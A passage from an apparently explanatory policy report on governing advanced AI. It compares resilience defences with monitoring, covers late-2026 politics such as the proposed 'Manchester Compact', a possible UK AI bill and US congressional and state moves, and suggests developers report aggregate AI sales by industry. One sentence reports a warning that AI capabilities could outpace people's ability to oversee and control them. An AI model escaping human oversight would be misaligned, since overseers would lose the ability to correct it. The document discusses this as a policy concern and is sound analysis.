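Similar measures would have worked in some of the cases that monitoring missed. SoundCloud's payment system makes automated listening unprofitable, so the service doesn't have to detect every fake account. Credit Suisse would have lost less money if it had demanded larger deposits from Archegos, even without knowing about Hwang's positions at other banks.

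Resilience still requires information. Incident reports show which defences are failing, and statistics on AI use show where to strengthen them next, but neither requires a list of everyone who uses powerful AI. Records from AI developers become less useful if many people run downloaded models, while records of payments and incidents remain useful. On the resilience view, it is therefore better to collect incident reports and statistics first, and to collect named records only for the largest businesses.

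It offers less help with a company that grows rich and influential lawfully. Such a company attacks nobody, so no defence stops it, and a government that wanted to track its growth would still need to know who owned it and what it earned. Defences also take time to build, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in them. Kapoor and colleagues think AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave some time. The AI Security Institute is less confident, and warned Burnham in late November that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain.

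### The politics in December 2026

Burnham responded to that warning on 30 November by calling for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The compact would have four principles: people can control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves beneficial purposes. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

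The second and third principles could produce useful records, but they are mainly about developers. The compact also needs American support. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global standards there (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

A British AI bill looks further away. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for one in September. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go. In November, the business committee recommended new laws on developers, including a duty to prevent harm. The government's reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators. *Britain prioritises international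 agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a bill, and that there is no timetable for one.

Prospects in the United States improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. His administration has been willing to restrict particular models through executive power, but he might not accept a permanent agency.

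The industry is also divided. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea of an industry regulator, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. States have moved faster. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require leading developers to hire independent auditors and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

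Most of these proposals concern the companies that build advanced models, so a federal law on developers is more likely than one on businesses that use AI agents. Congress could still learn about unwatched sectors if the law required developers to report how much AI they sell to each industry. Developers already have the billing data and could report the totals without naming customers.
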